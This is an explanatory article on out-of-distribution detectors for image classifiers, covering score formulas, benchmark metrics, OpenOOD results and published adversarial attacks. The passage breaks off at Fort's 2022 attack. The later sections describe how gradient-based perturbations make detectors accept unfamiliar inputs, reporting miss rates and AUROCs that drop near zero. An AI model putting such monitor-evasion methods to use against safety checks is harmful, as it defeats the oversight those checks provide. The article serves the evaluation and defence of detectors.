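# Why out-of-distribution benchmarks do not measure adversarial shift near the training distribution

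## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag inputs unlike the data a model was trained on. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one category from a fixed list. Their designers usually assume that the pictures they receive in use will come from the same distribution as the training pictures. Data from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all other data are OOD. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a user's selfie instead of labeling it as a dish.

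Researchers compare detectors on fixed collections of unfamiliar images, which nobody picked or altered to get past the detector. An opponent would pick or alter inputs so that they stay close to familiar data and the detector accepts them. Whether a good benchmark score indicates any protection against such an opponent depends on how detectors work and what the scores measure.

### A score and a threshold

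For each image x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers called logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the program outputs the class with the highest probability. There is no "none of these" class, so a cat–dog classifier given a photograph of an aeroplane must split the whole probability between cat and dog, and the split may be uneven. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and its average confidence in the digit it predicted was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the formula, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

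A detector computes a number s(x) for each image x and compares it with a threshold λ. If s(x) ≥ λ, it flags the image as OOD; otherwise it accepts the image and the classifier's label stands. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning engineers can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it. Engineers normally set the threshold using only ID data, typically so that the detector accepts about 95% of ID images.

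Four scores appear throughout the literature. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar input, although several of the original papers use the opposite sign.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity:

s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the same logits but skips the normalisation:

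s(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x))

(The general version also has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.) Softmax confidence does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (5, −5, −5) both give a confidence of 99.99%, but their energies are about −10 and −5. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave a confidence of 1.0 to an image from the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, far enough apart for a threshold to separate them.

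The other two scores work on features, the vector h(x) that the network computes in the layer just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure the Mahalanobis distance from that vector to the nearest class:

s(x) = minᵢ (h(x) − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μᵢ)

Here μᵢ is the average feature vector of the training images in class i, and C is one covariance matrix that all classes share. Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes a step count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot anyway. The formula suits classes that form Gaussian clouds of the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for this and found that the features failed it, so they dropped the assumption. Their score scales each feature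 vector to length 1, z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and takes the distance to the k-th closest training vector z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50.

None of the four scores directly measures whether an image came from outside the training distribution. MSP and energy depend on how the classifier weighs its known labels, and the two distances depend on features learned for telling the known classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a defect of the whole approach and that better formulas won't fix it. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The task hadn't required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis score did barely better than chance. MSP and energy can also make the opposite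 error, because an ordinary photograph like those in the training set can look OOD if it contains two known objects, which lowers the classifier's confidence.

Larger networks may learn richer features, and Li and colleagues agree that scale helps. But they also trained a classifier directly on the features of both ID and OOD images, which no real detector can do. Even with the largest network they tried, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on a hard test set. If two images have the same features, no formula applied to those features can tell them apart, and an adversary could exploit this.

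### Kinds of shift, near and far

Semantic shift changes which classes appear. If a classifier that labels images as cars or trucks receives an image of a dog, every label it could give is wrong. Covariate shift changes an image's appearance but not its correct label. The correct label for a noisy photograph or a cartoon of a truck is still "truck".

Rejecting the input is the only good response to semantic shift, but under covariate shift one would usually prefer the classifier to still label it correctly. Most OOD research therefore concentrates on new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the current version of a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry image of a dog as ID because "dog" is still one of the classifier's classes. Practice varies, though. The 2021 survey accepts that in medical imaging a cautious operator may want to reject anything that departs from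 the training data, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, classes dogs of a breed missing from the training set as OOD.

Near-OOD data come from unfamiliar classes that look like the training data, while far-OOD data come from unfamiliar classes that look clearly different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, small photographs of other everyday objects are near and handwritten digits are far. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), near-OOD sets have only a semantic shift, and far-OOD sets also have an obvious change of style. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for test sets to be sorted by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. For ImageNet, "near" therefore refers to difficulty for the detectors of 2023 rather than distance from the training data.

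Even near-OOD test sets may not be very close to the training data. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) describes a closer case, in which the known and unknown classes are different expressions on what may be the same face. It warns that the usual near-OOD benchmarks overlap with their training data much less than this.

### AUROC and FPR@95

The two most common metrics in results tables are AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly drawn OOD input gets a more OOD-like score than a randomly drawn ID input. A perfect detector scores 100%, and chance is 50%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is measured at the threshold where the detector correctly classifies 95% of whichever class counts as positive. It is the share of the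 other class that falls on the same side of that threshold.

Suppose five ID images score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five OOD images score 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The OOD scores of 5, 6 and 7 are each higher than four of the ID scores, and 9 and 10 are higher than all five. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible ID-OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 88%.

Computing FPR@95 requires choosing which class is positive. With only five images, correctly identifying at least 95% of a class means correctly identifying all of it.

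| Positive class | Threshold | What goes wrong | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | Flag everything from 5 up | One ID image of five (the 8) sets off a false alarm | 20% |
| ID | Accept everything up to 8 | Three OOD images of five (5, 6 and 7) get through | 60% |

The detector and the images are the same in both rows. Papers differ on which class they treat as positive, and readers who compare results between papers that chose differently will draw wrong conclusions. Lee, Liu, Sun and their colleagues all treat ID as positive. So did the first version of OpenOOD, but version 1.5 treats OOD as positive. AUROC does not depend on this choice, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. They also caution that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other, as OOD inputs probably are in most deployed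 systems.

Both figures depend heavily on the OOD images in the test. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, with ID as the positive class, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR@95 of 37.94% for the Mahalanobis score and 29.15% for nearest neighbours. The Mahalanobis score missed 9.24% of photographs of house numbers and 83.50% of photographs of places, so an opponent free to choose the images would send places. A tester who had used only house numbers would have thought the Mahalanobis score excellent, and better than nearest neighbours, which missed 27.97% of them.

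### Moving the score on purpose

An attacker can exploit a detector by choosing among existing images, but altering an image is usually more powerful. The basic method comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which concerned ordinary classifiers. An attacker who knows the network can compute the gradient of its error with respect to the image, which shows whether slightly raising each pixel's value would increase or decrease the error. Moving every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that increases the error gives an image that looks unchanged to a person. One network in the paper misclassified 89.4% of such images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

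Later attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. If a step changes a pixel value by more than ε from the original, the attacker sets it to the nearest value within that limit, which is called the perturbation budget. Papers usually state the budget in multiples of 1/255, because colour values in a standard image file run from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most eight levels.

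Nothing in the method requires the attacker to aim at the class label. Any score with a usable gradient will serve, including the detector's s(x). Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, define the two directions such an attack can take, with δ for the change to the image:

- OOD accepted: for an OOD image x, find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that brings s(x + δ) below the threshold.
- ID flagged: for an ID image x, find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that brings s(x + δ) above it.

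Their example for the first direction is a self-driving car that should slow down when fog covers the road. If an attacker makes the detector accept the foggy input as familiar data, the car does not slow down. The second direction makes the system refuse inputs it could have handled, which reduces availability and, if it happens often, makes operators lose patience with the alarm.

Suppose an attack lowers every OOD score in the toy example by 4.5, to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The OOD image now has the higher score in only 11 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC drops from 88% to 44%, worse than chance. A detector that accepts everything up to 8 now accepts all five OOD images. The original 88% was correct for the unaltered images, but it did not measure how far a small change to them could move their scores.

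### Novel, wrong or chosen

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running three questions together. Is the input novel? Is the prediction wrong? Did someone choose the input? Here is how they come apart for a cat–dog classifier:

| Input | Novel? | Label wrong? | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat, labelled dog | No | Yes | No |
| Dog of an unseen breed, labelled dog | Depends on the definition | No | No |
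| Aeroplane, labelled dog | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aeroplane, altered until the detector accepts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cat, altered until the label is dog | Disputed | Yes | Yes |

Under semantic shift, a classifier always mislabels a novel input, because the right label isn't available. But a wrong label doesn't imply a novel input, since a classifier can also mislabel an ordinary cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated error detection and OOD detection as two problems in 2016, and left adversarial examples to a separate paper. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) also separate error detection from OOD detection in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) go further in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that developers should judge a runtime monitor, a component that discards unsafe predictions while the system operates, by the wrong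 predictions it catches. They call catching wrong predictions out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) propose reserving the name "OOD monitor" for methods that examine the input itself. They would call anything that reads the model's features or outputs an OMS monitor and have testers score it against the model's errors. All four scores above would then be OMS monitors. This reclassification makes sense because nobody can tell from a high score alone whether the image was strange or the model misread an ordinary one.

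Whether someone chose the input depends on how the image reached the detector, which the pixels may not show. A test can cover this case only if a person or a search procedure chooses the inputs.

Researchers disagree about the last row of the table. The 2021 survey lists adversarial examples under covariate shift, while Dario and colleagues classify them as errors on ID data. Lee and colleagues built their detector to flag altered images along with OOD ones and counted each flag as a success, but *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts flagging an altered image as a mistake, because an altered cat is still a cat. An operator worried about wrong labels would want the flag only when the classifier mislabels the altered cat, for example as a dog.

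## The OpenOOD benchmark and what its scores cover

For years, researchers working on OOD detection picked their own test images. Zhang and colleagues charted the test data in more than 100 recent papers on OOD detection and open set recognition, a closely related task. They found no consistent pattern, so readers could seldom compare scores from different papers. Some researchers had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they later used to report results. OpenOOD is the best-known attempt to fix these problems, with shared datasets, shared code and a public leaderboard.

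Yang and colleagues released the first version in 2022, with 35 methods and nine benchmarks. Four are for OOD detection, four are for open set recognition, and one is for finding defects in industrial products from photographs. Version 1.5 came out in June 2023 and was still the latest release in June 2026. Zhang and colleagues published the journal article about version 1.5 in October 2024.

### Known and unknown images

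Version 1.5 has four standard benchmarks. Each takes one dataset as ID and borrows its unfamiliar images from other public datasets.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet |
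| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and comes from the same larger collection of tiny photographs as CIFAR-10, so the two differ in little except what the pictures show. The far sets for CIFAR are handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), surface patterns and scenes. ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset for researchers with less computing power. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, a larger ImageNet dataset, while NINCO has only 5,879 images.

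The near and far groups for ImageNet have changed between versions. The far group in Yang and colleagues' first version contained Textures, MNIST and SVHN, but not iNaturalist or OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues moved those two into the far group after seeing how easily detectors handled them. An older "near-OOD" score for ImageNet may therefore come from images that now count as far. NNGuide, a detector from 2023, has such scores, according to the comparison of test sets in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024).

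Many detectors have settings to tune, such as the k in the nearest-neighbour score, and version 1.5 keeps separate images for tuning them. For ImageNet-1K, testers tune on 5,000 ID photographs and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, then compute the final scores with 45,000 other ID photographs. For each CIFAR benchmark, they tune on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that do not appear in the test. The software tries several settings and keeps the one with the best AUROC on the tuning images.

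Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to methods that train on example outliers. In the first version, some classes in the outlier training data also appeared in the OOD test data, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 removes this class overlap, but the tuning images still come from the same sources as some of the test images, including OpenImage-O, one of ImageNet's far sets, and Tiny ImageNet, one of CIFAR's near sets. An engineer preparing for an opponent doesn't get sample images from the opponent's sources in advance.

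### Scores on the standard benchmarks

The 40 methods in version 1.5 consist of 20 post-hoc detectors, ten changes to how the classifier trains, four methods that also train on outliers, and six data augmentations. Zhang and colleagues report AUROC, FPR@95 and AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the ratio of OOD to ID images. Their main results table uses AUROC. Each near or far score is an unweighted average over the datasets in the group, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard despite having about an eighth as many images.

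The detectors below include the four from the previous section and two newer ones. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a score. ASH deletes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near / far | ImageNet-1K near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline (MSP) | 88.03 / 90.73 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
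| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 / 92.96 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

The CIFAR figures are averages over three trained copies of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. The ImageNet-1K figures come from one publicly available ResNet-50, a larger version of the same design.

On ImageNet-1K, ASH leads the softmax baseline by about 10 points on far data and about 2 on near data. The baseline misorders 14.77% of pairs containing one ID image and one far-OOD image, while ASH misorders 4.26%, a 71% reduction in errors. On near data, errors fall by only 9%, from 23.98% to 21.83% of pairs. Seven years of work on detectors after the 2016 baseline therefore produced large gains on images that look plainly different from the training data, but very little improvement on images that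 resemble it.

Near-OOD detection is harder, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors also score lower on near data because researchers had mostly designed and tested them on far data. Lorenz and colleagues' comparison supports this. The papers that introduced ReAct, ASH and nearest-neighbour detection all tested ImageNet detectors on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. OpenOOD puts two of those four sets in its far group for ImageNet and none in its near group.

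The labels "near" and "far" do not always match difficulty. On CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline scores 80.27 on near data and 77.76 on far data, so it separates other everyday objects from the training data slightly better than it separates digits, patterns and scenes. Zhang and colleagues sorted the CIFAR sets by content, and an image with very different content from the training data can still get a score that is no more unusual. They sorted the ImageNet sets by difficulty, which partly accounts for the gap between near and far scores there.

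No method is best on every benchmark. ASH is the best post-hoc detector in the ImageNet-1K table but falls almost 13 points below the baseline on near data for CIFAR-10. Methods that change how the classifier is trained do well on CIFAR but lose their advantage on ImageNet. Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier on example outliers, scores 88.30 on near data for CIFAR-100, against the baseline's 80.27. Zhang and colleagues point out that its training outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, which is half of the near group. On far data, which its outliers do not resemble, it scores 81.41, lower than the 85.67 of G-ODIN, which uses no outliers.

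### Blurred dogs and painted dogs

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that earlier papers, even theoretical ones, did not formally define OOD data. They call a distribution OOD relative to the ID distribution if the two have essentially no overlap. Formally, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every ε > 0, some region must contain more than a share δ of the OOD distribution's probability and less than ε of the ID distribution's.

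Read literally, this could make a heavily blurred dog OOD if the training distribution contains no such pictures. For image classifiers, however, Zhang and colleagues go by the label, and a blurred dog is still a dog. Their full-spectrum benchmarks put that rule to the test. The OOD images stay the same as in the standard ImageNet benchmarks, but three kinds of altered or newly collected images of known classes join the ID side:

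- ImageNet-C, with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise and blur at five levels of severity, from which testers draw 10,000 images at random;
- ImageNet-R, with known objects in other visual styles;
- ImageNet-V2, a fresh sample of photographs for the same 1,000 classes.

Most detectors lose more than 10 points on near data. On ImageNet-1K, the softmax baseline falls from 76.02 to 60.79 on near data and from 85.23 to 72.32 on far data. SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, falls from 73.78 to 61.21 on near data and from 90.92 to 83.04 on far data. The detectors evidently react to the change in appearance and flag known objects as unknown. MOS, which sorts classes into broader families during training, loses the least, falling from 72.85 to 66.17 on near data. Adding AugMix, which blends altered copies of each training image, raises SHE's near score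 to 69.66, the highest in the full-spectrum results.

Zhang and colleagues regard these flags as mistakes, since no human annotator would call a blurred dog a new kind of object. But the classifier's accuracy on this mixed ID set is only 54.35%, compared with 76.18% on the standard one, so an operator who wanted to catch the classifier's errors would welcome many of these flags. Full-spectrum AUROC measures whether a detector can tell new classes from changes in appearance, so flagging a blurred dog lowers the score even when the classifier has mislabelled it.

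The corruptions are also random, in that nobody searches the 75 combinations of type and severity for the one that would cause the most detection errors.

### Repairs to the test sets

An OOD test set should contain nothing from the known classes, which is hard to guarantee with photographs. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found in 2023 that popular OOD test sets for ImageNet contained objects from ImageNet classes. They chose the images for their own test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), by hand.

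The smaller benchmarks had the same problem. Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 images from the 10,000 in the Tiny ImageNet test set because they belonged to CIFAR-10 classes. Had those images stayed in, even a perfect detector would have scored badly. Suppose that a share c of the "OOD" images are really ID and get scores like any other ID images. A perfect detector wins every comparison that involves a truly novel image and half of the others, so:

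AUROC = (1 − c) + c/2 = 1 − c/2

With c at 12%, the best possible AUROC is 94%. The effect on FPR@95 is much larger. With OOD as the positive class, the detector must flag 95% of the supposed OOD images, but only 88% are novel. To reach 95%, it must also flag about 59% of the mislabelled ID images, and the same threshold flags about the same share of ordinary ID images. For CIFAR-100, 2,502 Tiny ImageNet images, a quarter of the set, had to be removed. With those images included, a perfect detector would have reached only 87.5% AUROC.

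Other faults made tests too easy. Zhang and colleagues dropped LSUN-R and TIN-R, resized versions of two datasets, because the resizing had left visible artefacts that a detector could pick up regardless of what the image showed.

SSB-hard is larger than most benchmarks for open set recognition, which usually divide one dataset into known and unknown classes, for example six classes of CIFAR-10 against the other four. Using one dataset keeps the style of the images constant but makes the task very small. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) keeps all of ImageNet-1K as known and picks unknown classes from ImageNet-21K by how close they are in meaning to the known ones, with the close ones going into SSB-hard. Later work went further in the same direction with ImageNet-OOD, which minimises differences in appearance, and with generated near-OOD images.

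How close an image is in meaning to the training data does not show how close it is under a given detector's score. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv proposed a benchmark in 2023 that sorts ImageNet-21K images into difficulty groups using the score of the detector under test. Zhang and colleagues object that this takes a great deal of computing and gives each detector different test images, so scores are not directly comparable. On similar grounds, they criticise a rival software library for including ImageNet-O, whose creators chose the images to fool one particular network and detector. These objections are sound for a leaderboard, but an attacker would choose images with a particular detector in mind, and a benchmark that uses the same images for every detector cannot reproduce that.

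### The same network, trained differently

A leaderboard score also depends on the classifier the detector is applied to. To measure this effect, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Their eight OOD sets included OpenOOD's near and far groups, two sets of very simple images (digits and clothing), and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

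Krumpl and colleagues found that a more accurate classifier makes a better base for OOD detection only up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Many researchers had assumed that this relation held generally. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which train on blends of images, raise accuracy but bring the features closer together and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD scores overlap more.

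Most of the low-accuracy networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the classifier. This training also shrinks the gaps between logits, and the networks then score lower on the benchmark. Someone who chose a network by its OOD score alone would tend to pass over the ones trained to withstand attacks.

Krumpl and colleagues then used an analysis of variance to measure how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. The kind of OOD data explained 34% of the variation. The interaction between recipe and detector explained 21%, far more than either did alone. When they left out near-OOD data, on which all the detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%. SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales a network's activations, had the best average rank across the 56 networks. But SCALE, ASH and ReAct all gave their best or nearly their best results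 on the original recipe, which their inventors probably used to develop them. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, and fDBD, which uses distances to the boundaries between classes, lost only about 2 points on average when the recipe changed.

The same experiments help to separate novelty from error. Krumpl and colleagues split the ID images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong, and computed an AUROC against the OOD images for each group. The results for three detectors were:

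| Detector | Correct ID vs OOD | Wrong ID vs OOD | Correct ID vs wrong ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

MSP is a fair detector of errors, and this hurts its novelty score because it treats misclassified ID images much like OOD ones. GRAM does equally well on both groups and is no better than a coin toss at finding errors. An ordinary AUROC mixes the first two columns in proportion to the classifier's accuracy a:

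AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong)

At 76% accuracy, MSP's two figures would combine to about 85%. A more accurate classifier would raise this combined figure even if MSP became no better at recognising novel objects. GRAM's number would hardly change, and despite its score of nearly 90%, GRAM would offer no protection against wrong labels on familiar images.

### Leading scores since 2023

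When OpenOOD version 1.5 appeared, the best near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K was 82.16, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix. Without AugMix, ASH scored 78.17.

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, reran 15 post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K with four networks, including several detectors from 2025. They report the mean of the near and far averages:

| Detector | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
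|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.63 | 87.13 | 79.78 | 81.53 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.64 | 90.33 | 82.46 | 80.49 |
| SCALE | 88.94 | 91.08 | 66.97 | 70.66 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 92.83 | 83.82 | 84.97 |

RegNet is a newer convolutional network, and the last two are transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. GEN scores the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

A combined mean still limits the possible near score. SCALE has the highest mean on ResNet-50. Its near score must be at least 77.88, because no far score can exceed 100, and it is at most 82.14 if its far score is at least as good as ASH's 95.74. On that assumption, three years after ASH's result, the leading post-hoc detector on the standard network gains at most about 4 points on near data. A better network seems to help more, since GEN's mean of 92.83 on RegNet implies a near score of at least 85.66.

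CADRef, a 2025 detector that compares an image's features with those typical of its predicted class, has the highest average across all four networks, at 87.12. GEN, from 2023, follows with 86.23. A detector can lead on one network and do poorly on others, as SCALE does, scoring more than 10 points below the softmax baseline on both transformers.

### No opponent in the tables

All these scores are averages over images drawn without regard to the detector. In symbols, AUROC is the probability that s(x) > s(x′), where x is OOD and x′ is ID. If an opponent may change each pixel of x by up to ε, the relevant figure is the probability that

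min s(x + δ) > s(x′), taking the minimum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The minimum can never be higher than s(x), so the published AUROC is an upper bound on performance against this opponent. ASH, which scores 95.74 on far data, could score anywhere from 95.74 down to zero against it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of wider impacts that adversarial attacks can easily compromise existing detectors, citing work by Inkawhich and colleagues.

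The public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six tables, covering the four standard benchmarks and full-spectrum versions of the two ImageNet ones. None of the tables includes adversarially attacked images, and neither does the list of benchmark datasets in the project's code repository, OpenOOD (2022). By June 2026, Yang and colleagues had added one more set of altered images, ImageNet-ES, to the full-spectrum benchmark for ImageNet-1K, but still listed no attacks.

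Yet Gursoy and Mansard used and extended what they describe as an "attack-data interface" in OpenOOD. This interface seems to have developed alongside the official benchmark. Lorenz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenOOD left attacks out, and they extended its code to add them. For ImageNet, they gave two of their four attacks a budget of 4/255, and used a patch of 60 by 60 pixels for a third, which alters only part of the picture. Both settings reappear in Gursoy and Mansard's paper.

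As Gursoy and Mansard describe the interface, a tester takes correctly labelled ImageNet photographs of known classes, runs a standard attack that makes the classifier mislabel them, and saves the results. The interface provides a common way to score detectors on how well they separate the saved images, which count as OOD, from unaltered ones. The attack doesn't optimise the detector's own score, and the procedure doesn't include altering images of unknown classes until the detector accepts them.

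Counting attacked images as OOD also conflicts with the full-spectrum rule, which uses an image's label to decide whether it is OOD. A detector that ignored every change of appearance would do well on the full-spectrum benchmark but could not flag an attacked image of a dog. This is the same disagreement as the one over altered cats in the previous section, but here it occurs within a single family of tests.

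Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 post-hoc detectors, and their results show that the standard scores can be badly misleading even for these simpler attacks. The table compares some of their AUROCs for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K with the standard near and far scores from version 1.5. FGSM and PGD are the one-step and many-step attacks from the previous section, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

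| Detector | Near | Far | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 | 70.45 | 4.08 | 60.76 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 74.42 | 0.12 | 63.79 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.10 | 90.18 | 68.43 | 55.74 | 58.09 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 69.99 | 0.19 | 60.88 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.25 | 52.93 | 99.95 | 49.18 |

An AUROC near zero means the detector rated almost every attacked photograph as more familiar than an ordinary one. PGD probably has this effect because it keeps altering the image after the label has changed, until the wrong class has a very large logit, and both energy and MSP rate an image as more familiar when one logit dominates. DeepFool stops just past the border between two classes, which leaves the classifier less confident and gives most detectors a weak signal.

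The Mahalanobis score, the weakest of the five on ordinary OOD images, is almost perfect against PGD and close to chance against the other two attacks. Someone choosing from the standard table would have rejected the only one of these detectors that catches PGD, and someone reading only the PGD column would have missed its failure against DeepFool. The 99.95 against PGD is also not evidence that the Mahalanobis score can withstand an attacker trying to evade it, because PGD was optimized to change the classifier's label, not to keep the features close to those of a known class.

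Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing for OOD detectors. The first, which they recommend for every new detector, uses strong standard attacks on the classifier. The last uses attacks designed for the detector itself, including ones that alter images of unknown classes so that the detector accepts them as known classes.

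## The 2022 attack on a leading near-distribution detector

Lorenz and colleagues reserved their last level of testing for attacks on the detector itself. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) had already tried something similar in *Better the Devil you Know*. They noticed that researchers who attacked classifiers nearly always started from images of known classes, while papers on OOD detection did not consider attackers. So they altered images of unknown classes until the classifier confidently gave each one a label they had picked at random.

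They tested two detectors for CIFAR-10 classifiers, both of which flag low confidence. ODIN flattens the softmax probabilities and nudges every image slightly towards higher confidence before reading the confidence off. The other, a confidence-calibrated classifier, learns during training to spread its probability evenly when it sees synthetic outliers. Both thresholds accepted 95% of ID images. ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered outliers from every source, but after 100 gradient steps per image the detectors missed these shares:

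| Source of the outliers | ODIN, 8/255 | ODIN, 16/255 | Calibrated, 8/255 | Calibrated, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| MNIST digits | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Random noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

The attack only maximised the classifier's confidence in the chosen label, which was enough because both detectors rely on that confidence. The low attack success rates are weak evidence of safety. ODIN caught nearly all the altered noise on this network but almost none on another. The calibrated classifier resisted the attack even when the image could be changed without limit, and Sehwag and colleagues suspect this was because its gradients gave the attack no useful direction.

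Adversarial training also helped less than expected. It cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 images from 100% to 22.9%, but the same attack starting from random noise still succeeded 87.9% of the time. Attacks starting from ImageNet images succeeded 44.9% of the time, and adding 5,000 ImageNet images to the training data as an extra "background" class reduced this to 7.4%.

### A detector that matched a person

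The detectors of 2019 were not very good at near-OOD detection, which left open whether better ones would also be harder to fool. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) raised the best AUROC from about 85% to 96%, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown. Its detector applied the Mahalanobis score to the features of a vision transformer that had been pre-trained on the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. A larger network, ViT-L/16, later reached 97.98%.

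For comparison, one of the three researchers sorted 3,780 of the tiny pictures by hand over three sessions, marking those that belonged to a CIFAR-10 class. The average AUROC was 95.90%. Fort and colleagues do not present this rough, one-person benchmark as the best a human could do. Some of the network's remaining errors were due to mislabelled test images, including a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer.

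In January 2022 Stanislav Fort attacked this kind of detector himself in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022). He compared four scores, including the softmax baseline, the Mahalanobis score and a newer variant of the Mahalanobis score.

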